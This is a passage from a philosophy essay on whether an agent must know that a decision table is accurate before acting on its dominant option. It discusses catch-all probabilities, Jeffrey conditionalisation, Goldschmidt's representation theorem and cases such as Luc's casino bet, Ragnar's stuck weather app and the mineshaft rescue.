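She may only need to find a limit on the 33rd column's probability. Suppose that the party is worth 100 more than no party if one of the 32 teams wins, and 5,000 less if the league cancels the game. She can treat the whole 33rd column as a cancellation. The party is then still better if the column's probability is below 100/5,100, or just under 2 per cent. She doesn't have to estimate how likely a new team is, because a new team would only improve the case for the party.

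This answers the Super Bowl example, and similar limits are available in many everyday decisions. However, it works only if nothing in the column, which includes everything the planner hasn't thought of, is much worse than a cancellation. So she now depends on a claim about the unlisted states, which could be wrong.

Assigning a probability to the column is also a problem. Bayesian philosophers call a possibility of this kind a catch-all, a term from Abner Shimony. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson (2024) documents wide agreement that catch-alls are defective because nobody can rationally assign them a probability. She quotes Wesley Salmon on their "utter intractability" and Richard Bradley asking what basis we could have for choosing a figure. Shimony, Salmon and Bradley all respond by defining probabilities only over the possibilities that an investigator or agent is considering.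 Others give the catch-all an indefinite probability or none at all.

The Bayesian reply is weaker if the agent's probabilities cover only the states she has thought of. Those probabilities sum to one whether or not the actual state is among them, so we can still ask Dom's question of whether she needs to know that it is.

De Canson defends the orthodox view, which keeps the catch-all. She argues that the case against catch-alls fails and that orthodoxy can explain how people become aware of new possibilities. In her main example, someone who has never heard of short stories wonders whether a wrapped book is a novel or a collection of poems. On the orthodox view, his set of possibilities is already complete because it includes the possibility that the book is neither. When he hears of short stories, an orthodox Bayesian represents the change by splitting that possibility.

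A person could also use evidence to choose a probability for the catch-all. Steele and Stefánsson (2021) observe that people learn to recognise the situations in which they are more likely to have missed something. If Ragnar has just moved to a country with unfamiliar weather, he can raise the probability that his list of states is incomplete. But he may learn how often he is surprised without learning how bad the surprises will be. If he has never seen an untreated road in an ice storm, his record of surprises doesn't help him put a value on the lift. For Professor Dec's agent, a catch-all with a probability of 2 per cent would be harmless if *L* were $9,700 but decisive if it were $97,000. De Canson's defence of catch-alls concerns their probability, so it doesn't resolve this difficulty about their value.

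### Where the probabilities come from

A Bayesian also has to explain how an agent arrives at her credences and changes them. The usual rule is conditionalisation. When an agent learns E, her new probability for any claim H is her old probability for H given E:

P′(H) = P(H | E).

E then has a probability of 1. If Ragnar looks outside and learns that it is raining, the probability of the "dry" column falls to zero, which excludes the column as surely as crossing it out would. So the agent has a complete table only until she learns something. After that, we can ask what entitles her to treat E as certain, just as Dom asked what entitled Professor Dec to stop at two columns. This is why Weatherson says that anyone who wants to replace knowledge with probabilities must explain how the probabilities change.

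Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule that avoids certainty. If an experience shifts the probability of E to some value *r* below 1, then

P′(H) = *r* × P(H | E) + (1 − *r*) × P(H | not-E).

Suppose Ragnar hears a noise on the roof that may be rain, and his credence in rain rises from 0.4 to 0.8. He thinks the bus has a 50 per cent chance of being late in the rain and a 10 per cent chance when it is dry. His credence that the bus will be late rises from 0.26 to 0.42 (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1), and he still hasn't ruled out dry weather.

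Weatherson replies that he has never had an experience that taught him the precise probability of something without also teaching him something else for certain, and that he has seen no reason to think anyone else has. A defender of Jeffrey's rule can say that Ragnar doesn't need to learn a fact about probability, because the noise changes his credence in rain and the rule adjusts his other credences to match. If so, a Bayesian agent can in principle change her mind without ruling anything out.

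The rule takes 0.8 as an input, so it doesn't settle whether 0.8 was a reasonable response to the noise. A nervous man who jumped to 0.99 could follow it just as well. If asked to defend his figure, Ragnar will probably mention things he takes for granted, such as that the roof is tin and that no birds nest there. He could give each of these a probability below 1 too, but then he would have to defend those probabilities. Weatherson has no proof that an ideal agent couldn't do this. He has a better case about human beings, who can't keep every possibility open while they decide how to get to work and so need some rule for excluding most of them.

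### Luc's lucky casino

The natural Bayesian rule lets an agent ignore a possibility if treating it as certainly false would not change what she should do. Under this rule, Professor Dec's agent could ignore the unlisted state as long as its probability was below 3 per cent. The version Weatherson discusses in 2012 also requires the possibility to be false.

His counterexample is Luc, who is in a casino with unusually generous odds. Luc has $1,000. If he bets $10 on 28, he has a 1 in 38 chance of winning $400. The bet has a positive expected value in dollars, about 79 cents. But extra money is worth less to Luc the more he has, and his utility for having *x* dollars is the square root of *x*. His full table, in units of utility, is:

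| | 28 (1/38) | Any other number (37/38) |
|---|---|---|
| Bet $10 | 37.417 | 31.464 |
| Decline | 31.623 | 31.623 |

Luc would gain about 5.794 units of utility by winning and lose about 0.159 by losing. The gain is roughly 36.5 times the loss, but the odds against him are 37 to 1, so he should decline. The expected utility of the bet is about 31.621, slightly less than the 31.623 he has now.

In fact, 28 will not come up. Luc should decline the bet, and he would certainly decline it if he treated 28 as impossible, so the rule allows him to delete the "28" column. Declining then strictly dominates. Weatherson argues that this badly misrepresents Luc's situation. In the full table the choice is very close, since by Luc's own standards the bet costs him about 12 cents. He should accept if he could bet $1 to win $40, and he should accept the original bet if his utility were *x* to the power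 of 3/4. The shortened table doesn't show how close the choice is. The knowledge requirement keeps the column because Luc doesn't know that 28 will lose.

Luc makes the right choice on either table, so the example shows that a table can give the right answer while misrepresenting the reasons for it, but not that the rule leads to wrong choices. A defender of the rule could require that the decision also stay the same if the stakes or utilities were somewhat different, and this stricter rule would keep Luc's column.

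The rule has a more practical weakness as a method of deliberation. To find out whether he may delete the column, Luc has to work out what he should do with the column included, and by then he doesn't need the shorter table. A rough estimate of *L* and *m* would sometimes be enough, but a close case like this one needs the full calculation.

The rule also has to apply to all the omitted states taken together. Suppose Professor Dec's agent faces ten unlisted states, each with a probability of 0.005, and in each of them C2 pays $9,700 less than C1. Together they have a probability of 5 per cent, so she should take C1. C1 is still better if she deletes any one of them, so each deletion passes the test on its own, but C2 dominates once she deletes all ten.

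In the 2024 book Weatherson adds that the required probability must vary with the decision. He is happy to ignore a 1 in 500 chance of a shower on a fine day, but it would be absurd to ignore a 1 in 500 chance of a house fire when deciding whether to buy insurance. The threshold formula gives the same result. If insurance on a $250,000 house costs $400 a year, going without it saves $400 in a year with no fire and loses $249,600 in a year with one. The probability of no fire must be above 0.9984 to justify going without insurance, but here it is only 0.998.

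He also objects that without the condition about truth, an agent could omit the state that actually obtains. With the condition, he suspects that the rule is a form of Knowledge Allows Exclusion and not a rival to it. But the two differ in the case of Ragnar's stale weather app. There is no ice on the road, and the forecast may make an ice storm improbable enough to ignore, so the rule allows Ragnar to delete the ice storm column. The knowledge requirement doesn't allow this if Ragnar doesn't know that there is no ice. With the condition about truth, the rule therefore seems closer to the view that justified true belief is enough.

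### Probabilities conditional on knowledge

One can combine the two approaches by letting knowledge determine the probabilities. In *Do We Really Need a Knowledge-Based Decision Theory?*, Fassio and Gao define this position as the view that an agent should maximise expected value, where the probability of a claim *p* is P(*p* | K). Here K is everything the agent knows, and P is a suitable prior, a measure of how likely things are before taking that knowledge into account. Anything she knows has probability 1, and anything she knows to be false has probability 0.

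If Professor Dec's agent knows that S1 or S2 obtains, then Dom's state has a probability of 0 and she can take C2 without considering it. Otherwise, she gives Dom's state the probability her knowledge supports and compares it with the threshold. Alice, for example, knows that the wheel is fair and has 38 numbers, so she gives 28 a probability of 1/38. An agent uses knowledge to rule out some possibilities and probabilities to weigh the rest, and she can act without knowing which of those is true.

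John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley tentatively suggested in 2008 that known claims should have a probability of 1. Moritz Schulz's proposal is stricter when the stakes are higher, so an agent may have to know that she knows something before she can treat it as certain.

Fassio and Gao class Weatherson's 2012 view as a stronger version, because he also wants the columns to match what the agent knows. The versions differ when a state has a probability of 0 but the agent doesn't know that it is false. For example, a pointer that is equally likely to stop anywhere on a circle has a probability of 0 of stopping exactly at the top, though it might. If two bets are identical except that the first pays an extra dollar when the pointer stops there, they have the same expected value, but the first weakly dominates the second. Weatherson's table keeps the column in which they differ.

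Supporters present the theory as a compromise between more objective and more subjective theories. If it is very likely to rain but the forecast has given no sign of it, it seems irrational to carry an umbrella, so the relevant probabilities can't be objective chances. They also can't be whatever credences the agent happens to have. Fassio and Gao quote Daniel Greco's example of a man who is certain that Martians are conspiring against him and buys a lot of tin foil to make protective hats. His credences may be coherent, but his purchases are irrational. A knowledge-based theory gives him no reason to buy the foil, since he doesn't know that there are any Martians.

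Fassio and Gao argue that the compromise has problems like those of its rivals. In one of their examples, Grace is searching for her keys and remembers only that she left them somewhere in the dining room. She looks straight at them on an otherwise empty table, but she forms no new belief and goes on searching elsewhere. She hasn't learned anything, so given what she knows, the keys are no more likely to be on the table than on the sofa. The theory therefore implies that she should keep searching, which Fassio and Gao find as unacceptable as buying the foil. They admit that some philosophers don't share this intuition, and they don't claim to have refuted the theory, but they think its supporters still need to give a substantial reason for adopting it.

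### Goldschmidt's theorem

Goldschmidt, in *Foundations for Knowledge-Based Decision Theories* (2024), tries to show what such a reason could look like. Supporters often appeal to the norm that people should act only on reasons they know. Goldschmidt points out that nobody had derived the expected utility formula from this norm, and proposes to derive the formula from constraints on how an agent's preferences should depend on her knowledge.

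Goldschmidt represents an agent's knowledge by her ken, the set of states compatible with everything she knows. A ken shrinks as the agent learns more, so when Ragnar looks outside and sees rain, his goes from {rain, dry} to {rain}. Savage gave each agent one preference relation over acts, but Goldschmidt gives her one for every possible ken E, which represents what she would prefer if she knew E and nothing more. An agent who has ruled nothing out has the ken Ω, the set of all states. A ken is null if an agent with the ken Ω would not care what her acts led to in its states, which in the finished theory means that it has probability 0.

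There are seven axioms. Those whose names begin with K concern all the non-null kens, while the others are Savage's own postulates applied to preferences at Ω:

- K1: at every ken, preferences are complete (the agent can compare any two acts) and transitive.
- K2: if a ken divides into finitely many smaller ones, and the agent would find *g* at least as good as *f* at each of the non-null ones, then she finds *g* at least as good at the original ken. If she would strictly prefer *g* at any of them, she strictly prefers it at the original ken.
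- K3: her ranking of outcomes is the same at every ken.
- P4: which of two events she would rather bet on does not depend on the prizes.
- P5: she is not indifferent between all acts.
- P6: if she strictly prefers one act to another, she can divide the states into finitely many events, each so minor that changing either act's outcome to any given outcome in just one of them would not alter her preference.
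- K7: if two acts have the same outcome in every state in her ken, she is indifferent between them.

The theorem states that an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function *u* and a probability function P such that, at every non-null ken E, she ranks acts by their expected utility, calculated with *u* and P(· | E). Since E represents everything she knows, this is a knowledge-based decision theory. The axioms don't mention utility or probability, so the proof derives both.

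The main step in the proof shows why the probabilities must be conditional on knowledge. It starts with two acts, *f* and *g*, and changes their outcomes only outside E, so that the altered acts have identical outcomes there. By K7, someone who knew that E was false would be indifferent between the altered acts. Someone who knew that E was true would rank them as she ranks *f* and *g*, because their outcomes inside E are unchanged. By K2, someone who doesn't know whether E is true must rank the altered acts in the same way. So preferences at E match preferences at Ω conditional on E, and Savage's theorem represents these preferences by expected utilities with conditional probabilities.

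K2 is the sure-thing principle stated in terms of knowledge, as in Savage's story about the businessman. Savage used the story to motivate his postulate but kept terms for knowledge out of the postulate itself, and Goldschmidt restores them.

Goldschmidt says the aim is to expose the assumptions behind the theory, not to justify or refute it. Some of these assumptions are doubtful. K2 fails when knowledge changes the outcomes. In an example by Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry, someone would read a book if she knew that A wrote it, or if she knew that B did, because she enjoys thinking about the author's other works. If she knows only that one of them wrote it, she may reasonably watch television instead. K7 can seem reckless, because it requires a person who knows that it is Wednesday to be indifferent between a guaranteed ice cream and an act that brings ice cream on Wednesday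 but death on any other day. The framework also assumes that agents know all the logical consequences of what they know, and the theorem doesn't cover someone who learns something with a prior probability of 0, such as the exact result of an infinite series of coin tosses.

The theorem also assumes much of what Stu and Dom were asking about. Goldschmidt takes the states to be detailed enough to include every contingency the acts depend on and, like Savage, defines acts as functions from states to outcomes. An agent whose ken is Ω has ruled out none of the listed states, but by assumption she hasn't overlooked a relevant state or filled in a cell incorrectly. If Ragnar never thought of ice storms, the theorem doesn't apply to him until somebody adds them to Ω.

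The proof also does not require E to be what the agent knows. It would work equally well if E were everything she was certain of, or everything she justifiably believed, as long as these beliefs were consistent and included their own logical consequences. Goldschmidt notes that the theorem and its proof are formally similar to a result by Paolo Ghirardato, who was not concerned with knowledge.

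## Why would a true or justified belief in the table not be enough?

Goldschmidt's proof doesn't depend on E being knowledge, so it doesn't settle whether an agent must know something, justifiably believe it or merely be certain of it before she deletes a column or trusts a cell. Philosophers disagree about this, and they argue mostly from cases in which someone has one of these attitudes but lacks another.

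### Believing the table

On the most permissive standard, an agent may use any table that she fully believes. Greco's man with the tin-foil hats meets this standard. He is certain that the Martians are conspiring against him, so his table needs only one column:

| | The Martians attack |
|---|---|
| Wear a foil hat | Safe |
| Go bareheaded | Scrambled mind |

Wearing a foil hat is better in the table's only column, so the agent has a valid dominance argument for buying foil. Most people would still call the purchase irrational.

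One could defend this standard with the philosopher Isaac Levi's account of full belief. Levi held that an agent's full beliefs determine what she regards as a serious possibility, so she has no reason to consider a state inconsistent with them when she deliberates. She needs reasons to change her full beliefs, but she does not have to justify the ones she already has. A follower of Levi can say that the man chooses correctly given his beliefs, and that any mistake lies in how he came to believe in the Martians.

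Separating bad choices from bad beliefs is often useful, for instance when predicting what the man will buy. But as a standard for using tables, full belief favours careless people. The fewer checks someone makes before becoming certain, the more columns it lets her delete. Someone who was always certain which state obtained could defend every choice by dominance.

### Justified beliefs that turn out to be false

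A stricter standard requires the agent's belief to be justified but allows it to be false. The philosopher Juan Comesaña is its best-known recent defender. In his main example, a hungry person accepts what looks like candy from a friend, bites it and finds that it is a marble. Comesaña thinks she was rational to put it in her mouth.

Marushak (2023), in a review of Comesaña's book *Being Rational and Being Right*, explains how the theory leads to this verdict. Comesaña holds that a person's evidence consists of what her experience justifies her in believing, unless something else she has learned undermines that justification. "This is candy" can therefore be part of her evidence even though it is false, and it rules out the possibility that she is holding a marble. If her evidence included only what she knew, it would leave that possibility open. Comesaña's standard therefore lets the person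 delete the column for the actual state, which Weatherson's rules forbid.

Marushak points out that Comesaña never gives a fully specified decision problem. If the agent keeps the marble column in her table, eating will usually still be the better option. Suppose candy is worth 1 to her, biting a marble is worth -10, and refusing is worth 0. She should then eat if the chance of a marble is below 1 in 11. A supporter of the knowledge requirement can therefore agree that eating was rational because the risk was small. Marushak doubts that, if marbles were deadly, we would still think it rational to eat something merely because it looked like candy.

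Marushak mainly objects that experience rules out too little. The candy might contain razor blades, or the person might have a fatal allergic reaction to a sweet she has often eaten safely. People ignore these possibilities as readily as they ignore the marble, but the look of the candy doesn't exclude them. Comesaña can't say that the person infers their absence from her evidence, because he denies that such an inference adds to her evidence. In his theory, evidence has probability 1, and an inference that falls short of proof doesn't justify that much confidence. So either her table needs a column for razor blades, or something other than evidence allows her to leave it out.

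A more general argument also supports tolerating false beliefs. Timothy Williamson has proposed that a belief is rational only if it amounts to knowledge. Cohen and Comesaña, in *Rationality and Truth*, reply that people would then be irrational many times a day. If a child takes her father's car keys while he is in the shower, his belief about where they are would become irrational, although he has no way of noticing the change. On their view, a belief is rational when the person's evidence sufficiently supports it, even if that evidence doesn't guarantee that the belief is true.

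This account of belief is convincing, but applying it to tables takes a further step. The father can rationally believe that his keys are on the hook even though there is some chance that they are not. When he deletes a column, he treats that chance as zero. If being wrong would mean losing his house, it might be rational for him to keep the belief but not to delete the column. So even if a dominance argument doesn't require the belief to be true, a justified belief is not always enough.

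### Three winter mornings

Adding truth to justification gives the standard of justified true belief. Ragnar's weather app can be used to test it. Suppose that one winter morning in twenty is icy, and that each day's weather is independent of the day before. On Monday the app is working and correctly shows a mild morning. Overnight it gets stuck, so on Tuesday it still shows Monday's weather, but Tuesday happens to be mild too. On Wednesday the app is still stuck, and there is ice on the road.

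On all three mornings, Ragnar leaves the ice storm out of his table and takes the lift as the dominant option. On Monday he knows that there is no ice. On Tuesday his belief that there is no ice is justified and true, and on Wednesday it is justified but false.

It is hard to call Tuesday's choice irrational. Ragnar has the same grounds as on Monday, and he can defend the choice without claiming that the lift is dominant. Suppose he knows that the app gets stuck on about one morning in a hundred. The chance that there is an ice storm the app doesn't show is then about 1 in 2,000. The lift is 98 points worse than the bus in an ice storm, which lowers its average score by about 0.05 points, and it is at least 1 point better on any other morning. So he should take the lift. The knowledge requirement only rules out the argument that the lift is better whatever the weather.

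Tuesday's choice is still open to criticism. When the app is stuck, its screen gives no information about ice. Over twenty such mornings, Ragnar could expect to gain at most 38 points by taking the lift on the nineteen mild ones and to lose 98 on the icy one. With a working app, he would take the lift on the mild mornings and the bus on the icy one. He reasons as well on Tuesday as he did on Monday, but he can't rely on the result in the same way, because his method would serve him badly if he kept using it while the app was stuck.

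The three mornings also make justified true belief look like an awkward compromise. If the standard depends on how well Ragnar reasons from his evidence, it should treat Tuesday and Wednesday alike. If it depends on how well his table is connected to the weather, it should treat Tuesday differently from Monday. Justified true belief does neither, since it uses a coincidence to group Tuesday with Monday.

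Weatherson describes another way a justified true belief may not be enough. Coraline has read in a reliable book that the Battle of Agincourt took place in 1415. Someone offers her a bet on this. If the date is right, she wins $1, and if it is wrong, she loses the number of dollars written on a slip of paper. She saw the slip a few minutes ago and it clearly showed a billion, but for some reason she is convinced it shows 10. She thinks of the bet as a free dollar, accepts it and wins.

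Weatherson calls the bet wildly irrational, because neither Coraline's memory nor a history book is reliable enough for such odds. But he thinks her belief about the battle is rational, and it is certainly true. So she has a rational true belief that the state in the losing column doesn't obtain, and she is still irrational to leave that column out of the table. A defender of justified true belief can answer that she also relied on her belief that a mistake would cost only $10, which was neither justified nor true. If the standard applies to everything she relied on in drawing up the table, it rules out the bet without requiring knowledge.

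### Reasons and excuses

Hawthorne and Stanley, in *Knowledge and Action*, give the best-known argument for a knowledge standard. They propose that people should treat a claim *p* as a reason for acting only if they know *p*. They add that knowing *p* is enough to make it appropriate to treat *p* as a reason when the best option if *p* is true differs from the best option if *p* is false.

To apply this to dominance, let *p* be the claim that Ragnar's table is accurate. If *p* is true, the lift is best. If the table omits an ice storm that is happening, the bus is best. Since the best option depends on *p*, Ragnar may use the table as his reason for taking the lift only if he knows that the table is accurate.

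Much of the evidence for requiring knowledge comes from the way people criticise each other. In one example, Hannah follows a hunch that a restaurant is down a street on the left. When it isn't, her companion complains that she shouldn't have gone that way because she didn't know. But a hunch isn't a justified belief either, so the example doesn't show that a justified belief would be insufficient. Fassio and Gao report that even philosophers who accept a knowledge requirement tend not to find cases like this one compelling.

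Someone holds a lottery ticket with an expected return of $2 and sells it for $5 on the grounds that it will lose. Hawthorne and Stanley say that selling is the right choice but that the seller's reason is unacceptable, even if the ticket does lose. The seller's belief is true and extremely probable, so the example is good evidence that truth and high probability are not enough. It is weaker evidence that justified true belief is not enough, because one can doubt that odds alone justify believing outright that the ticket will lose. Ragnar could likewise be making the right choice on Tuesday for a reason he isn't entitled to use.

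Hawthorne and Stanley also describe a woman whose husband goes missing in a war. She waits five years, reasonably concludes that he is dead and remarries. When he returns from captivity, he can complain that she remarried without knowing that he was dead, and they think he need not accept her justified belief as an excuse. But he can complain only because he is alive. If he had died in the first week and she had remarried on the same evidence, it is hard to imagine anyone objecting. The complaint may depend on her belief being false, not on her lacking knowledge.

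The obvious objection is that someone can have every reason to think she knows something when she doesn't. Hawthorne and Stanley answer that she then breaks the rule but has an excuse. They compare her with someone who makes a false statement in good faith. We may excuse the speaker, but they think her needing an excuse shows that there is a rule against saying what one doesn't know. Excuses also depend on knowledge. A doctor who uses a needle when he knows that he doesn't know it is safe has no excuse, even if it turns out to be safe. We may excuse him if he can't be expected to know that he lacks this knowledge. By this standard, Ragnar breaks the rule on Tuesday and Wednesday but has a good excuse both times.

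Williamson explains such excuses more fully by adding two norms to the main norm for belief. On his account, people should also be disposed to comply with the main norm, and they should do what someone with that disposition would do in their situation. The father who is wrong about his keys violates the main norm but complies with the other two.

Cohen and Comesaña object that this groups Ragnar with people who reason badly. In one of Williamson's cases, a device scrambles a woman's brain so that she reaches a conclusion that goes strongly against her evidence. Williamson thinks that she complies with the same two norms. Suppose that on Thursday Ragnar's app is working again and warns of ice, but he has a fever and concludes from the warning that the road is clear. Nobody would blame him for taking the lift. But he makes an error on Thursday that he didn't make on Tuesday, and excusing him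 on both days doesn't identify that error. Cohen and Comesaña say that he is blameless on both days but rational only on Tuesday. A defender of the excuse reply could distinguish better excuses from worse ones, but would need a standard of good reasoning from evidence to do so, which is roughly what Cohen and Comesaña mean by rationality.

Williamson's view has the advantage that one norm explains both what is wrong with a false belief and why a misled person deserves some credit. Cohen and Comesaña doubt that a belief's falsity makes it wrong to hold. A pianist who adds notes to a Mozart sonata for artistic effect plays it incorrectly, but she need not be doing anything wrong. They think someone with strong but misleading evidence can likewise be permitted to believe something false, and may even be required to.

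### Catherine's inheritance

Kim, in *An externalist decision theory for a pragmatic epistemology*, argues that Gettier cases are counterexamples both to Hawthorne and Stanley's principle and to Weatherson's rules. Catherine's honest parents tell her that she will receive a small inheritance when she buys her first house. None of them knows that her sister has stolen and spent the money. By luck, a distant relative has set aside another inheritance for the same occasion. Catherine has a justified true belief that she will receive an inheritance, but she doesn't know it. Kim thinks it still seems legitimate for her to write the inheritance on her decision table.

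Hawthorne and Stanley or Weatherson could insist that Catherine may not use the table, because she doesn't know that it is accurate. Kim grants that this makes their principles consistent with the case, but objects that it explains nothing. He wants to use a theory of decisions to understand what knowledge is, and this reply uses her lack of knowledge to explain why she may not use the table. His objection matters less to someone who wants to know what entitles an agent to use a table. Hawthorne and Stanley expressly accept that a lack of knowledge can explain why an act is irrational. On their view, acting on the claim that a lottery ticket will lose is irrational because one doesn't know that it will. The more serious difficulty with the reply is that Catherine doesn't seem to have done anything wrong.

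Kim's alternative begins with the Bayesian rule that Weatherson tested on Luc's bet. Under this rule, an agent may take a claim for granted if doing so doesn't change which options are best. Suppose Catherine can go home by train, which is worth 0.5 to her, or by cab, which is worth 0.7 if the roads are clear and 0.2 if there is traffic. She thinks the chance of traffic is 25 per cent, so the cab has an expected value of 0.575 and is better than the train. The cab is also better if she assumes the roads are clear, so she may take that for granted.

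Kim notices that dominance makes this test too easy to pass. Since the lift beats the bus in both rain and dry weather, Ragnar would pass whether he took rain or dry weather for granted. So Kim also requires the agent's evidence to favour the claim over its negation.

Kim also requires an objective description of the decision. If there has been an accident that Catherine hasn't thought of, an observer should add that possibility to her table before judging how strong her evidence is. Kim adds a possibility only if it is actually true and affects how likely the listed states are, which excludes far-fetched sceptical scenarios. Once an observer adds the theft of the inheritance, the parents' word no longer supports Catherine's belief, so it isn't warranted.

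Ragnar's belief on Tuesday fails in the same way. Once an observer takes the stuck app into account, the screen is no longer evidence about that day's weather. The chance of ice goes back up to 1 in 20, and the bus becomes the better option. This explains what was wrong with Ragnar's table better than just saying that he didn't know. But Ragnar can't apply the test, because he doesn't know the app is stuck. Kim presents the test as a way for others to evaluate a decision, and admits that he has no procedure for identifying all the relevant facts. His account therefore allows that Catherine could be reasonable in writing down the inheritance, even though her belief fails the objective test.

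### Following the requirement from the inside

Levi's view also suggests why an agent can't follow the knowledge requirement as a separate instruction. If Ragnar fully believes that his table is accurate, he will say that he knows it is. He can distinguish full belief from knowledge in other people, or in himself last week, but not in his own current beliefs. So he will use the same tables whether his rule requires him to know that they are accurate or only to fully believe it.

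Hawthorne and Stanley have an example that seems to show otherwise. A man believes that his hands are dirty even after he has washed them. He knows that he is paranoid about this and forces himself to disregard the belief. He appears to be following an instruction to act only on knowledge, even though this goes against his own belief. Levi could reply that the man doesn't fully believe his hands are dirty, because he treats their being clean as a serious possibility. Requiring knowledge can also prompt useful checks. If a friend asks Ragnar how he knows there is no ice, he may look at when the app last updated. But once he has made every check he thinks worthwhile, he has only his full belief to go on.

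Fassio and Gao show that an agent in this position can be unable to follow a knowledge-based theory. Someone badly wants a chocolate bar. She remembers seeing one in the kitchen and another in the living room, which is slightly nearer. Both memories seem equally trustworthy, but her partner has come home early and eaten the bar in the living room. So she knows that there is a bar in the kitchen but doesn't know that there is one in the living room. Given what she knows, there is a 1 per cent chance that the second bar has gone. A bar is worth 101 to her, and walking to the kitchen costs 1:

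| | Bars in both rooms (0.99) | Bar in the kitchen only (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the kitchen | 100 | 100 |
| Go to the living room | 101 | 0 |

She knows that the kitchen has a bar, so the states in which it has none have probability 0. The expected value is 100 for the kitchen and 99.99 for the living room, so she should go to the kitchen. But nothing she is aware of would lead her to trust one memory more than the other, so from her viewpoint the two bars are equally likely to have gone. If she gives each memory a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the expected value is 98.99 for the kitchen (0.99 × 101 − 1) and 99.99 for the living room. If she takes both memories for granted, her table has a single column and the living room strictly dominates.

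The example doesn't depend on the tiny margin of 0.01. If walking to the kitchen subtracted only 0.1, the knowledge-based values would be 100.9 for the kitchen and 99.99 for the living room, but the living room would still look slightly better to her. Fassio and Gao say that such a conflict could arise whenever someone's choice depends on two claims she takes herself to know and she knows only one of them.

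The knowledge-based theory recommends that the agent go to the room that has a bar in it. This is partly because knowledge guarantees truth, so if she knows that a bar is in the kitchen, it is there. She would do better by following the theory, but she can't tell what it recommends.

### Is any norm transparent?

Fassio and Gao report a general reply from supporters of knowledge-based norms. Williamson observes that people can also be unaware of what they believe, mistaken about it or unsure of it, so a rule that refers only to an agent's beliefs can fail to guide her too. The philosophers Moritz Schulz and Sarah Moss make the same point about decision theories, and Schulz expects virtually any such theory to have this problem.

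Hawthorne and Stanley describe someone who gradually stops feeling cold. At some moment she is certain for the last time that she feels cold. According to a theory based on subjective certainty, she should bet on feeling cold at any odds at that moment but not afterwards. She can't tell which moment it is, so she can't follow this theory perfectly either.

Fassio and Gao answer that some theories still guide people better than others. People are only occasionally wrong about their own current attitudes, whereas anyone with a reasonable but false belief is likely to mistake it for knowledge. This is a good reply to the claim that all theories are equally bad guides. They also suggest that a theory could avoid the problem completely by using only information immediately available to introspection, since anyone who is awake has access to some of her own thoughts and impressions. The example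 of feeling cold counts against this suggestion, because feeling cold is just the kind of state that introspection should reveal. Fassio and Gao acknowledge that such a theory would have other important problems.

Moss adds that a knowledge-based theory can guide our judgements of other people, and of our own past choices, even when it couldn't have guided the original decision. Fassio and Gao reply with a well-known case. Ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, a flood is coming, and the rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten miners, blocking the wrong one saves none, and blocking neither saves nine. Given what the rescuers know, the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, so blocking one saves five on average, fewer than blocking neither.

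Someone who knew the miners were in shaft A would advise the rescuers to block it, and the rescuers might later say that they should have. Both judgements depend on where the miners were, not on what the rescuers knew. The doctor who uses a needle without knowing it is safe is a better example for Moss, because we criticise him for not knowing even if the needle turns out to be safe. But he may also have lacked a justified belief that it was safe, so the criticism doesn't clearly support requiring knowledge rather than justified belief.

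### Knowledge that an agent cannot use

In a second version of the mineshaft case, the rescuers have information that makes it 99 per cent likely that the miners are in shaft A, but they have no time to work this out. A reliable source tells them only that they have useful information. Blocking A saves 9.9 miners on average, given the probabilities that the rescuers' knowledge supports, while blocking neither saves 9 and blocking B saves 0.1. A knowledge-based theory therefore recommends blocking A. Fassio and Gao think that the only responsible choice is to block neither, because the rescuers can't tell which shaft the miners are more likely to be in. Rescuers who accept the theory also face a dilemma. They know that blocking neither isn't the best option according to the theory, so if they choose it, they do what they believe they shouldn't.

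Hawthorne and Stanley distinguish a right choice from an available reason, which helps with part of this case. They hold that a fact about probability can't be an agent's own reason if she doesn't know it, so the rescuers can't block shaft A for the reason that the miners are probably there. But Hawthorne and Stanley also say that expected utility determines what it is rational to do, so they seem committed to saying that blocking A is rational.

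Grace looks straight at her missing keys without noticing them, so she fails to gain knowledge that is easily available. One could say that seeing the keys undermines some of what she knew before, to avoid concluding that she should keep searching. Fassio and Gao answer that having less knowledge wouldn't help. If she still knows that the keys are in the dining room, they are no more likely to be on the table than anywhere else in the room. If she doesn't know that, the probability is spread over more places, so the keys are less likely to be on the table.

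Another option is to count everything that Grace is in a position to know. Fassio and Gao object that an agent may be unable to know all these facts together. Someone who hasn't noticed the rain may be in a position to know that it is raining, and also in a position to know that she doesn't know it is raining. But she can't know both at once, because learning the first would make the second false. Similarly, an agent might be in a position to know one set of facts that makes a claim 90 per cent likely and another set that makes it 10 per cent likely, but not both sets together. The theory would then provide no single probability for her table.

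These two cases are objections to using knowledge to set the probabilities, but they don't show that an agent may reason from dominance without knowledge. Neither the rescuers nor Grace has a dominance argument that the knowledge requirement would block. Someone could therefore require knowledge before an agent deletes columns and still say that Grace should weigh what she sees and the rescuers should consider how much they can work out in time.

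### Rational, blameless and reliable

Ragnar's four mornings help to separate three questions that people often run together when they ask whether he "may" use his table. The answers below follow Cohen and Comesaña's view of rationality:

| | Rational choice? | Blameless? | Success he can rely on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: working app, no ice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tuesday: stuck app, no ice | Yes | Yes | No |
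| Wednesday: stuck app, ice | Yes | Yes | No |
| Thursday: working app, ice, fever | No | Yes | No |

Williamson would put "No" in the first column for Tuesday and Wednesday and use the second column to explain why this sounds harsh. But he would then also have to put "No" for Thursday, when Ragnar reasons badly. The first column is therefore more informative if a choice can be rational without knowledge.

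The facts still matter if we accept this. González de Prado Salas notes that people seem able to act rationally on false considerations, although it is plausible that only facts can be objective reasons for acting. On Wednesday the ice is a reason for Ragnar to take the bus, even though it is rational for him to take the lift.

The case for the knowledge requirement is strongest in the last column. Suppose the colleague who drives Ragnar to work hears about Tuesday's trip and wonders whether to use his app to decide when to take the car out for the rest of the winter. She wants to know whether his table left out the ice storm because the app had ruled it out or because the screen was stuck, and she can't tell from their safe arrival. She isn't interested in whether he was rational or blameworthy.

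## May an agent always take the dominant option on a table it knows?

Ragnar knew on Monday, when his app was working, that there was no ice on the road. Knowledge Allows Exclusion therefore allowed him to leave the ice storm off his table, no matter how badly the lift would have done in one. But in some cases an agent seems to know that a table is accurate and would still be foolish to take the dominant option. These cases seem to count against the principle, even though it may seem safer than the knowledge requirement because it concerns only agents who have knowledge.

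### Barry and the genie

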